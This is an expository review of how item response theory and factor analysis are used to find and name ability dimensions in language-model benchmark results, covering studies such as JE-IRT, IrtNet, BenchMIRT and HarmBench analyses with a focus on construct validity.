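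A change of axes also preserves the span of the ability space, which is the set of all patterns of strengths and weaknesses across the models that weighted sums of the fitted dimensions can produce. Only the weights needed for a given pattern change. With 16 dimensions and 112 models, most conceivable patterns are impossible, so the span contains information about how the models differ. With 232 dimensions, the 112 ability vectors can be linearly independent, in which case every pattern is possible and the span contains no information.

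A direction can have a stable meaning if researchers define it by contrasting groups of questions chosen independently of the fitted model. Yao and colleagues subtract one group's average question vector from another's, then score every question by the cosine between its vector and the difference. Rotating JE-IRT's axes turns the direction and the question vectors together, so the scores stay the same. If researchers applied this method to IrtNet's α, stretching the axes could change the scores.

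A contrast between language models would also work for IrtNet. Let δ be the average ability vector of the models specialised in mathematics minus that of the models specialised in medicine, and score each question by α·δ. Changing the axes or zero point doesn't affect this score, because it is the difference between the two groups' average log-odds of success on the question. With one model in each group, at θ = (2, 0) and θ = (0, 2), a question with α = (1.5, 0.2) scores 2.6, so the mathematics model's odds of success are about 13 times the medical model's. The score reflects whatever differences between the groups affect their success on the question, so if the mathematics models are also better at giving a number in the accepted form, it includes that advantage along with any advantage in mathematics.

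## Evidence for abilities that cut across benchmarks

Published results count against the simplest form of the view that a question's vector records only which benchmark the question came from. That view makes two testable predictions: questions in the same benchmark should have nearly the same vector, and the vectors should be useless for predicting results on a benchmark left out of the fitting. It is harder to establish whether the published results also show that the vectors record skills.

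### Learned clusters and MMLU's subjects

MMLU is a good place to look for differences within a benchmark, because its 57 subjects share a format and a scoring rule. Yao and colleagues scaled JE-IRT's vectors for MMLU questions to length 1, divided them into 57 clusters with k-means, and compared the clusters with the subjects. Their main measure was normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 I(C; S) / (H(C) + H(S))

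H(S) is the entropy of the subjects, which measures the uncertainty about a randomly chosen question's subject, and H(C) is the same measure for the clusters. I(C; S) is how much knowing a question's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its subject. NMI is 1 if clusters and subjects coincide, and 0 if knowing the cluster doesn't help in guessing the subject. JE-IRT's clusters had an NMI of 0.38 with ModernBERT and 0.41 with MPNet.

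How good these scores are depends on the number of questions, because smaller samples produce more agreement by chance. Random groups would score about 0.03 with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, but about 0.3 with only the 1,200 or so in the test set. Purity, the share of questions that belong to the most common subject in their cluster, suggests that the agreement is more than chance with either number of questions. It was 0.35 with one encoder and 0.37 with the other, while random groups would get around 0.15 at most.

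Yao and colleagues conclude that a cluster often maps cleanly to one dominant subject, while many subjects are split across clusters. The purity figures don't support the first claim, since the dominant subject supplies only a little over a third of a cluster's questions on average. They base the second claim on homogeneity, I(C; S)/H(S), being slightly higher than completeness, I(C; S)/H(C). But the fractions have the same numerator, so the difference shows only that H(C) is larger than H(S), which happens when the clusters are more even in size than the subjects.

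They explain the partial agreement by saying that questions cluster by the abilities they require, which need not match textbook subjects. Noise would explain it equally well. Suppose that 50 biology questions and 50 physics questions fall into two clusters like this:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 10 |
| Physics | 10 | 40 |

The NMI between clusters and subjects is 0.28. The clusters might match skill perfectly, if 40 of the biology questions need recall and 10 need a calculation, and the reverse is true in physics. Or they might follow subject, with a fifth of the questions in the wrong cluster by accident. Both cases produce the same table of clusters against subjects, so no measure of agreement with the subjects can distinguish them.

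The scores barely changed when Yao and colleagues restarted k-means from ten random starting points or varied the number of clusters. However, all these runs used the same vectors, including any noise in them. Comparing the clusters from the two encoders with each other would be more informative. In the example, two fits that both followed skill would agree perfectly (an NMI of 1), while two that followed subject, each with its own random errors, would have an NMI of only about 0.10.

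### A direction for arithmetic

Yao and colleagues also looked for a particular skill. They took the questions in MMLU's elementary, high school and college mathematics subjects as group A and the remaining questions as group B, and defined an arithmetic direction as the difference between the average vectors of the two groups:

v = (μ_A − μ_B) / ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

A question's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and v. Questions in physics, economics, statistics and machine learning scored high on average, although none of them were in group A.

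The top-scoring question in a subject often requires a calculation. In astronomy, the solver has to find the ratio of the sunlight reaching Mercury at its nearest and farthest points from the Sun, 0.304 and 0.456 astronomical units away. The farthest point is 1.5 times as far as the nearest, and sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so the answer is 1.5², or 9:4. In college chemistry, the solver has to average two measurements, 3.42 and 5.82, to get 4.62.

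The two questions that Yao and colleagues highlight are less convincing. One is the virology question about prevalence, but nobody can calculate its answer because the printed wording omits the number of cases. The other, from the subject "global facts", asks how many times Japan's GDP per capita multiplied between 1950 and 2016, with 5, 10, 15 and 20 as options. It gives no GDP figures, so a model has to remember the two values or the approximate growth. Every subject also has a top-scoring question, whether or not any of its questions need arithmetic. In formal logic, the top question asks for an indirect truth table and contains no numbers.

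For comparison, Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure on the raw output of MPNet, before any training on answers. The three mathematics subjects ranked highest, and every other dataset scored below 0.2. The top virology question was the recall question about polyomaviruses, which has numbers among its answer options. The top astronomy question was a conceptual one about whether the eye can separate two close stars.

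This comparison makes it unlikely that JE-IRT merely inherited its ranking from the text encoder. Training on models' answers seems to have moved some calculation-based questions closer to mathematics. Because all these questions come from MMLU, this is evidence that the vectors record more than benchmark identity. But it concerns a skill that cuts across subjects within MMLU, and the examples don't show the same skill connecting MMLU with a benchmark in another format.

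The comparison also doesn't show that the raw vectors lack information about calculation. JE-IRT computes every question vector from the raw one, so whatever marks the Mercury question as a calculation was already in its raw vector. A classifier trained on raw vectors, with examples of calculation and recall questions, might find such questions just as well. The evidence is mostly selected examples, so it doesn't show how often JE-IRT's ranking is right. To measure that, people who hadn't seen the scores would need to rate a random sample of questions for how much calculation they require.

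Difficulty could also have affected the direction, because the formula averages the question vectors at full length, and in JE-IRT harder questions have longer vectors. If the mathematics vectors pointed the same way as the others but were twice as long, v would point in that common direction, and a high score would have nothing to do with arithmetic.

Two odd results make this possibility worth taking seriously. Under JE-IRT, professional law was similar to many mathematics and science subjects. When Yao and colleagues built a direction for biology, subjects such as foreign policy and US history ranked high on it, whereas nutrition, anatomy and medicine ranked high with the raw vectors. Yao and colleagues suggest that law shares multi-step reasoning with mathematics, and that biology shares factual recall with history.

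These explanations are plausible, but Yao and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results, and differences in difficulty would produce much the same pattern. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 did poorly on both law and subjects that need calculation, but much better on US foreign policy. To separate difficulty from skill, one could scale all the vectors to length 1 before averaging and compare only questions with similar average accuracy.

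### Predicting results on an unseen benchmark

A dimension that measured arithmetic wherever it occurs should help predict results on a new benchmark. A program could estimate each model's arithmetic ability from MathQA and MMLU, recognise from the text of GSM8K's problems that they need arithmetic, and predict which models will do well. A dimension that only marked questions as belonging to GSM8K could not help, because the program could not learn it without GSM8K answers in the training data.

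Chen and colleagues held out each of eight benchmarks in turn, trained IrtNet on the rest of the data, and predicted every model's accuracy on the held-out benchmark. They report the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across models. An error of 0.10 means that predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points. The table also lists each benchmark's average accuracy and its gap from the mean of the other seven averages.

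| Held-out benchmark | Average accuracy | Gap from the other seven | IrtNet error | EmbedLLM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| GPQA | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LogiQA | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MathQA | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MedMCQA | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

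IrtNet's errors mostly follow the gaps, with a correlation of about 0.83, so it tends to do badly when the new benchmark is unusually easy or hard. A simpler rule, which uses no information about any model's abilities, is to predict that every model guesses at random. On GPQA, which has four options per question, this rule would miss the average accuracy by only 0.04 and would almost certainly beat IrtNet's error of 0.26. On PIQA, which has two options, it would miss by 0.28 and would probably beat IrtNet's 0.36.

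The error of 0.04 on MedMCQA, which looks like the clearest success, is hard to interpret without the spread of the models' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, predicting the average for every model would do equally well, but if it is 0.10, IrtNet explains about 84 percent of the variance. Chen and colleagues plotted the predictions and found that they almost coincide with the true scores, so IrtNet has probably captured real differences between models if those scores range widely. Those differences could still come from a single general ability, because a model that is better at most things tends to be better at medicine too. The training data also contains questions similar to MedMCQA's, since several of MMLU's subjects are medical and use four options.

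GSM8K has the same average accuracy as MedMCQA but a prediction error nearly five times as large. This is disappointing if one of IrtNet's dimensions measures arithmetic, because the training data still included MathQA and MMLU's mathematics subjects. But the models' scores may vary much more on GSM8K, so even a prediction with an error of 0.19 could be useful.

Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with JE-IRT, measuring the share of individual answers it predicted correctly. Leaving out MathQA or LogiQA reduced accuracy only slightly, while leaving out PIQA or MMLU reduced it more. Leaving out GPQA reduced accuracy substantially with MPNet but much less with ModernBERT, which is consistent with GPQA's mean direction being closer to that of the other benchmarks with ModernBERT. More generally, they found that losses tended to be smaller for benchmarks that point in the same direction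 as the rest.

Differences in average accuracy may again explain some of this pattern. The models fail about two thirds of MathQA's questions and 71 percent of LogiQA's, so a program that predicted failure every time would be right about that often. On PIQA, it would be right only 22 percent of the time. A program trained mainly on benchmarks where models often fail could therefore do well on MathQA and badly on PIQA without learning anything about reasoning or physical common sense.

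MMLU is an exception to this tendency. Under ModernBERT, its mean direction is close to that of the other benchmarks, yet leaving it out hurts prediction considerably. Yao and colleagues explain that MMLU's subjects point in many directions, which the mean hides. Leaving out MMLU also removes about two fifths of the training questions, but the number of questions probably matters less than their variety. IrtNet loses only 2.3 points when Chen and colleagues cut its training data to 1,000 questions drawn from all the benchmarks. Yao and colleagues accept that JE-IRT can't be expected to predict performance in directions its training benchmarks don't cover.

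### Two dimensions across sixteen benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, uses a wider mix of benchmarks and far fewer dimensions. It fits a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions. Six of the 16 benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten are from the suite Ai2 uses to test the safety of its Olmo 3 models. Ai2 gave the fitting program no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two dominant dimensions emerged, which Ai2 named "general reasoning" and "safety".

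Ai2 then correlated the 100 models' values on each dimension with their scores on each benchmark. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with "general reasoning" | Correlation with "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| IFEval | Reasoning | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
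| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Ai2 doesn't explain the minus signs in the safety column. The most likely reason is that the dimension runs from safe to unsafe, so a higher value means a model complies with more harmful requests. This wouldn't be a problem, because the sign of a fitted dimension is arbitrary. The safety benchmarks could instead count harmful answers, so that a low score is good. But Ai2 calls ToxiGen, whose correlation is also negative, fairly saturated because models average 92 percent on it, which makes sense only if a high score is good. If the dimension does run from safe to unsafe, the −0.41 for MATH means that models with better mathematics scores tend to be safer. If low scores on the safety benchmarks are good instead,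 it means those models tend to be less safe.

BBQ is the best example of a benchmark whose scores don't match the skill it is labeled as testing. It tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, for example with a question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer correctly, a model also has to keep track of the two people and use only the evidence given. BBQ scores correlate at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and at −0.06 with the safety dimension, so a low score may reflect poor comprehension rather than prejudice.

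WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer system, and here a model scores well by refusing or failing to supply that knowledge. WMDP scores have a correlation of −0.89 with the reasoning dimension. This is about as strong as the correlation for most of the reasoning benchmarks but in the opposite direction, as one would expect if more capable models know more of the dangerous facts.

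Answer format could still explain part of this. BBQ and WMDP are multiple-choice benchmarks, like MMLU-Pro and GPQA, whereas HarmBench and similar benchmarks score a model's written reply to a harmful request. But MATH and IFEval also require written answers, and both correlate with the reasoning dimension at about 0.7. That dimension therefore doesn't only measure how well models handle multiple-choice questions, though it may depend on whether a task has a checkable answer.

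Ai2 also found differences within benchmarks. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 2,000 try to trick a model into doing something harmful, and the other 250 are harmless and test whether it refuses too readily. The harmful prompts are more closely related to the safety dimension, and the harmless ones to reasoning. In HarmBench, requests such as writing a phishing email align with safety, with or without extra context, but requests to reproduce copyrighted lyrics align with it much less. One plausible reason is that a model can pass the copyright questions if it hasn't memorized the lyrics.

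These splits can come from things that vary within a benchmark, though not from which benchmark a question belongs to. For example, the two parts of WildJailbreak reward opposite behaviour. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 percent on the harmful part and zero on the harmless part, so any method fitted to the answers would tend to separate them.

BenchMIRT also predicts individual answers that were missing from its training data. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a rule that assumes a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. This rule already accounts for the model and the benchmark, so the nine-point gain must come from differences between questions in the same benchmark. But those questions can differ in difficulty as well as in the skills they require. Suppose every model gets the same half of a benchmark's questions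 right and the other half wrong, so the models don't differ in any skill. The simple rule would be right half the time, while a program that knew each question's difficulty would always be right.

To isolate the contribution of skills, the comparison needs a baseline that also accounts for how hard each question is. A bifactor model would do this by giving each question its own difficulty, and each language model a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes code for fitting such a model to benchmark results. If BenchMIRT's two dimensions predicted missing answers better than the bifactor model, the improvement could not be due to question difficulty or a language model's overall strength on a benchmark.

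The same two dimensions emerged each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. By contrast, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that fits with two and three dimensions on 15 small benchmarks were mostly unstable. The usual diagnostic, R-hat, is close to 1 when separate runs of the estimation agree, and it exceeded 1.05 in 28 of the 30 fits. Some of that disagreement could be harmless, since R-hat also rises when two runs find the same solution with the signs reversed. Ai2's result makes it unlikely that its dimensions depend on the starting values, but repeating the analysis on the same data can't show whether a different set of models or benchmarks would produce them.

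Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal different dimensions. It used six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, so it is not surprising that the two main dimensions roughly separate reasoning from safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analyzed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. BenchMIRT's single safety dimension may therefore mostly measure refusal, which its harmful-request benchmarks have in common. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also treats safety benchmarks as covering several kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few for HarmBench.

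Another limitation is that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier. Ai2 also found that a benchmark's plain average is slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking models on randomly chosen new questions. The two dimensions are more useful for examining individual questions and shortening tests. A tenth of the questions, chosen with BenchMIRT's estimates, generally gave nearly the same results as the full set about which models were stronger on the underlying dimension. Ai2 chose these questions from the same 16 benchmarks it had used to fit BenchMIRT, so the method may work less well on new benchmarks. Ai2 also warns that a developer could use the estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

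## From a statistical dimension to a named ability

Ai2 found the same two dimensions, "general reasoning" and "safety", each time it fitted BenchMIRT from scratch, and they help to predict answers that weren't used in the fitting. But the names could still be wrong, because a dimension reflects whatever makes some models succeed where others fail, and several attributes could produce the same pattern of successes and failures.

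Suppose the models that are good at arithmetic also print their answers in the accepted format, and all the other models are bad at both. A dimension fitted to math problems will then be the same in every run and predict new answers equally well, whether it is called "arithmetic" or "answer format". Only a model with just one of these abilities could show which name is correct.

### Construct validity

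In psychology, a construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the scores reflect it. The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl (1955), *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains how the two best-known tests of construct validity apply to language models. Convergent validity requires different measures of the same construct to agree, so models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another. Discriminant validity requires these measures to agree more with each other than with measures of something else. If scores on mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with geography trivia scores as with each other, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

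In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a table for making these comparisons. As Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains, it covers at least two distinct constructs, each measured by at least two methods. For language models, the constructs might be arithmetic and medical knowledge, and the methods might be lettered options and written answers. These invented correlations show what a researcher would look for:

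| Scores compared | If scores reflect skill | If scores reflect format |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with options, arithmetic in writing | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic with options, medicine with options | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Arithmetic with options, medicine in writing | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Two arithmetic tests that both use lettered options could correlate at 0.8 in either case, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

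*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Correlations alone can't establish this. Newer language models tend to score higher in both arithmetic and medicine, so a model's release date would correlate with both scores, but the date doesn't cause the models to answer correctly. By this standard, a researcher who calls a dimension "arithmetic" is making a claim about why models get questions right.

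### Model size

Larger language models tend to do better on most tasks, so a dimension that mainly reflects size could be mistaken for almost any ability. Kearns looked for such a dimension in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The data cover 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 19 tasks from BBH.

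Kearns used factor analysis, which treats a model's score on a whole task as a weighted sum of its values on a few latent dimensions, called factors, plus a task-specific error. The weights are called loadings. In a fit with five factors, one accounted for 72 percent of the variance the five explained together and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. A curve based only on the logarithm of model size explained 47 percent of this factor's variance. Kearns concludes that the factor stands for model size, and says the same of the "artificial general ability" that the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in earlier data from the leaderboard.

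To separate size from ability, Kearns made two changes. One was to let each factor depend on size:

f = w log n + ε

Here f is a model's value on the factor, n is its number of parameters, w is the strength of the effect and ε is whatever size doesn't explain. The other change replaced each score B with log((B − c)/(1 − B)), where c is the score expected from guessing. With four options, a score of 62.5 percent is halfway between the guessing score and a perfect score, so it becomes 0. The transformation lets scores level off near the bottom and the top, as they do in item response theory.

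With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns takes this to show that the dominant factor was illusory. But transforming the scores and leaving size out gave shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the size term had almost no effect on them. The transformation broke up the dominant factor, perhaps helped by a different placement of the axes, which also affects how much variance each factor explains. The three new factors still follow size about as closely as the old one did.

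Another of Kearns's results is better evidence about size. Subtracting the part of each task's scores that a size curve predicts lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If size were the whole explanation, the correlation should have fallen to about zero. Much of what makes a model good at many tasks at once has little to do with its number of parameters. It could still reflect scale in a broader sense that includes the amount of training text, which the parameter count doesn't measure.

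A dimension that correlates strongly with model size could still be an ability, since larger models may reason better. But the correlation makes discriminant validity hard to establish. If reasoning, vocabulary and factual knowledge all improve with size, a dimension that follows size will correlate with tests of all three, and calling it "reasoning" is arbitrary. Comparing models of the same size would help show which name fits.

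The effect of model size also depends on which models are in the sample. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. The open models in their sample range only from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. They report that seven of the factors are only weakly related to size. The eighth, for truthfulness and following instructions, correlated with size at 0.72, mainly because of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

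The new factors may reflect task difficulty rather than the skills Kearns names them after. The largest of the three factors loads on simple counting and parsing, the next on reasoning steps and sarcasm, and the smallest on keeping track of changes over many steps. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. This is expected whether the factors measure three different skills or easy, medium and hard versions of the same one.

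Factor analysis can split a single ability into two factors. Suppose six models differ in only one ability. On easy tasks they score 0, 50, 100, 100, 100 and 100 percent, and on hard tasks 0, 0, 0, 0, 50 and 100 percent. Two easy tasks correlate at 1, but an easy task and a hard one correlate at only 0.43, so the analysis produces two factors. Transforming the scores prevents this only to the extent that real scores follow the curve the transformation assumes.

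### Scoring method

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of eight safety benchmarks shows how a scoring method might be mistaken for an ability. They fitted a separate one-dimensional model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates, and then applied factor analysis to the estimates for the 134 language models with complete data. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

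| Benchmark | What it tests | How it is scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
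| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |

"Refusal strictness" has the most support of the three names. Ability on HarmBench correlates at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, and both correlate at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A general tendency to refuse would produce this pattern. "Safety" would be a worse name, because a model that could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones should do well on all three benchmarks.

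The other two names are harder to defend. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. The factors match the scoring methods more closely. All four benchmarks that use a language model as judge share a factor, and the only two that use string matching share the "contextual harm" factor. This suggests that "contextual harm" may partly measure how models phrase their replies. A string-matching program searches for set phrases, such as "I cannot", so it could miss a refusal that a language model would recognise. If some models tend to word their refusals unusually, their scores on both benchmarks could be wrong for the same reason.

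This is an inference from the table that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't test, and there are reasons to doubt it. It works only if both programs reward refusal phrases, and Health-ORSC, whose name refers to over-refusal and safe completion, may reward answering instead. In that case, a habit of phrasing should make the two abilities correlate negatively, but they correlate at 0.58. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that the two benchmarks don't share the strong negative relationship with OR-Bench-Hard, which is what one would expect if they measured skill at judging harm in context. Having a language model rescore the same replies would help test the inference. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, the original scoring probably separated them.

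The researchers describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs", and treat only the existence of at least two dimensions as firmly established. Their test for choosing the number of factors gives three in one version and two in another. When they fitted multidimensional models directly to all the questions, adding a third dimension improved predictions for new language models, but less than half as much as adding the second had.

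Format also seems to influence the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found. They report in an appendix that for most factors the main tasks share an output format. Three factors consist mainly of classification tasks and three others mainly of tasks that require written text. The two groups also differ in scoring, because a language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the written answers. Maimon and colleagues argue that the factors nevertheless group tasks by the behaviour they require, regardless of format. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks but belong to different factors.

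### Naming the dimensions in advance

Except for Ilić and Gignac's general factor, the factors described so far come from exploratory models, which produce unlabeled dimensions that researchers name afterwards. In a confirmatory model, researchers decide in advance which questions belong to which named dimension. This makes the names easier to test, because a bad grouping should predict answers poorly.

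Stewart, Botter and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* to find out whether safety benchmarks measure a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests. They used HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 percent, because the other three candidate datasets on the HELM Safety leaderboard were too easy to be informative, with averages of 92 to 94 percent. Their response matrix has 81 models and 398 prompts, and a reply counts as a pass only if two language models both give it full marks.

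HarmBench already groups its prompts in two ways. One divides them into 199 direct requests, called "standard", 99 requests set within a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The other groups them by seven kinds of harm, such as cybercrime and misinformation. Stewart and colleagues built a confirmatory model from each grouping, fitted all their models to 80 percent of the answers, and used them to predict the rest.

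The paper measures accuracy by log-loss, the average cross-entropy per answer, where lower is better. Predicting a 67 percent chance of passing for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The table also includes the log-loss on the training answers, which follows from the paper's AIC values (AIC combines the training fit with a penalty for each fitted number).

| Model | Fitted numbers | Log-loss, training answers | Log-loss, held-out answers |
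|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 877 | 0.466 | 0.470 |
| One dimension, equal discriminations | 479 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate per prompt | 1,275 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory, two dimensions | 1,754 | 0.244 | 0.287 |
| Exploratory, three dimensions | 2,631 | 0.243 | 0.284 |
| Exploratory, ten dimensions | 8,770 | 0.247 | 0.284 |
| Three named dimensions | 1,039 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
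| Seven named dimensions | 1,363 | 0.218 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 in the top row makes one dimension look worse than it is. The two-parameter formula includes the version with equal discriminations as a special case, so with the best possible values it would fit the training answers at least as well. It fitted them much worse, so the fitting program didn't find those values. Stewart and colleagues therefore use 0.322 as the main figure for one dimension. The three named dimensions still beat it in all five random splits of the data, by 0.064 on average. They also do better when every prompt has the same discrimination, with 0.263 against 0.330 for one dimension. HarmBench therefore almost certainly measures more than one thing.

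Naming the dimensions in advance probably helped in two ways. First, the confirmatory model estimates only two numbers for each prompt, while the three-dimensional exploratory model estimates six from only about 65 training answers, which leaves more room to fit chance patterns. But about two thirds of the difference between the models was already present on the training answers, where fitting chance patterns is an advantage. The exploratory model would have matched the confirmatory one exactly if two of each prompt's three discriminations had been set to zero. The second benefit therefore seems to be that the labels led the fitting program to a better solution that it didn't find without them.

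For this reason, the lead over the exploratory models is limited evidence for the names. A better test would be to sort the same prompts into three random groups of the same sizes. If the random groups predicted much worse than HarmBench's own, that would show that the content of the groups matters.

The results don't single out one set of names either. The scores of 0.258 and 0.255 differ by less than the variation between splits, which was about 0.006 for each. Yet the two groupings share only the copyright category. A direct request for help with a cyberattack counts as "standard" in one and as "cybercrime" in the other. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three dimensions because they predict almost as well with fewer fitted numbers. That is a sensible reason to choose a model, but it doesn't show which attributes cause the answers.

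A confirmatory model also tests only how the questions are grouped, and the same group can have several names. The copyright dimension could measure a model's willingness to refuse copyright violations or how much protected text it has memorised. The 100 prompts and the log-loss are the same under either name. Stewart and colleagues think memorisation is the main cause, which is plausible, but their models can't test this.

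The correlations between the dimensions provide some discriminant evidence. The standard and contextual dimensions correlate at 0.785, so models that refuse direct requests usually refuse requests in context too. Copyright correlates at only 0.451 with the standard dimension and 0.603 with the contextual one. Among the seven kinds of harm, most pairs without copyright have correlations between 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright's correlations with the others range from 0.34 to 0.64.

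Based on these figures, copyright might be the only real exception to a single refusal tendency. To check, Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts and compared one dimension with separate standard and contextual dimensions. Separating them reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278 and helped in all five splits. The comparison used the two-parameter formula that had fitted the full data badly, so part of this small gain may again come from the fitting. Stewart and colleagues say the gain doesn't establish two distinct constructs.

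### Equally able models from different developers

If HarmBench measured only refusal, two models with the same refusal ability would have the same chance of passing any given prompt, whoever built them. Psychologists look for violations of this rule by testing for differential item functioning, where a question is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another.

Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by estimated ability, then compared the two developers' models within each band. For example, if 6 of 8 OpenAI models in a band pass a prompt but only 1 of 4 Anthropic models does, the odds of passing are 3 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 3 for Anthropic, which gives an odds ratio of 9. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines these comparisons across the bands into one odds ratio per prompt, which should be close to 1 if the developer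 makes no difference.

With so many prompts, some will show large ratios by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 response matrices in which the developer had no effect and recorded the most extreme result in each. They flagged a real prompt only if its result was more extreme than 95 percent of these recorded results.

Matching models on a single refusal ability flagged 13 of the 398 prompts, but matching them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability left only one flag. The single score probably caused many of the flags by mixing different attributes. Two models can have the same overall score even though one is better at refusing dangerous requests and the other is less likely to reproduce song lyrics. They will then differ on individual prompts, and if those differences vary by developer, they will show up as a developer effect.

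Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching within categories can also hide real differences. If one developer's models had memorised less protected text, they would get higher copyright abilities, and comparing them only with models of equal copyright ability would remove the difference.

Their results with a less strict cutoff also suggest that some developer effects remain. When they judged each prompt separately at the 5 percent level, they flagged 94 prompts with a single ability and 50 with the three separate ones. Chance alone should produce about 20. Part of the excess may not be real, because models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so the groups of 21 and 11 models contain less independent information than the same numbers of unrelated models would.

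The closed models passed 78 percent of the prompts on average and the open ones 51 percent, but no prompt met the strict cutoff for differential functioning, even when models were matched on a single ability. The gap in average scores therefore isn't evidence that the prompts work differently for the two groups, which is why the comparison has to match models on ability. This result isn't evidence that the single ability is correctly named either, since a misnamed ability can affect both groups in the same way.

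### Comparison with human judgments

Maimon and colleagues tried to validate their eight factors against evidence from outside the benchmarks. The factors were already stable. Leaving out any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees, and leaving out 30 percent of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees. The factors could also predict how models would do on many new tasks from the results of just 12 models.

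The evidence for the factors' names is weaker. Maimon and colleagues gave two language models descriptions of the tasks with the strongest loadings, asked them to suggest names and then edited the suggestions. Different prompts led to the same interpretations, which shows that the task descriptions suggest certain names, but not that the tasks measure the skills described. The factor for "social and ethical judgment" has its highest loading, 0.38, on a test of recognising toxic comments, so it explains only about 14 percent of the variance in that test's scores. Its loading on MMLU is almost as high, at 0.33.

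The outside comparison was with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Across the 13 models with data from both sources, the average of the eight factors had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings. The correlation was higher for a plain average of the task scores (0.86) and for a single question-answering task, HotpotQA (0.97). The result suggests that the factors retain information about which models people like, but averaging them can't show whether any one factor is named correctly.

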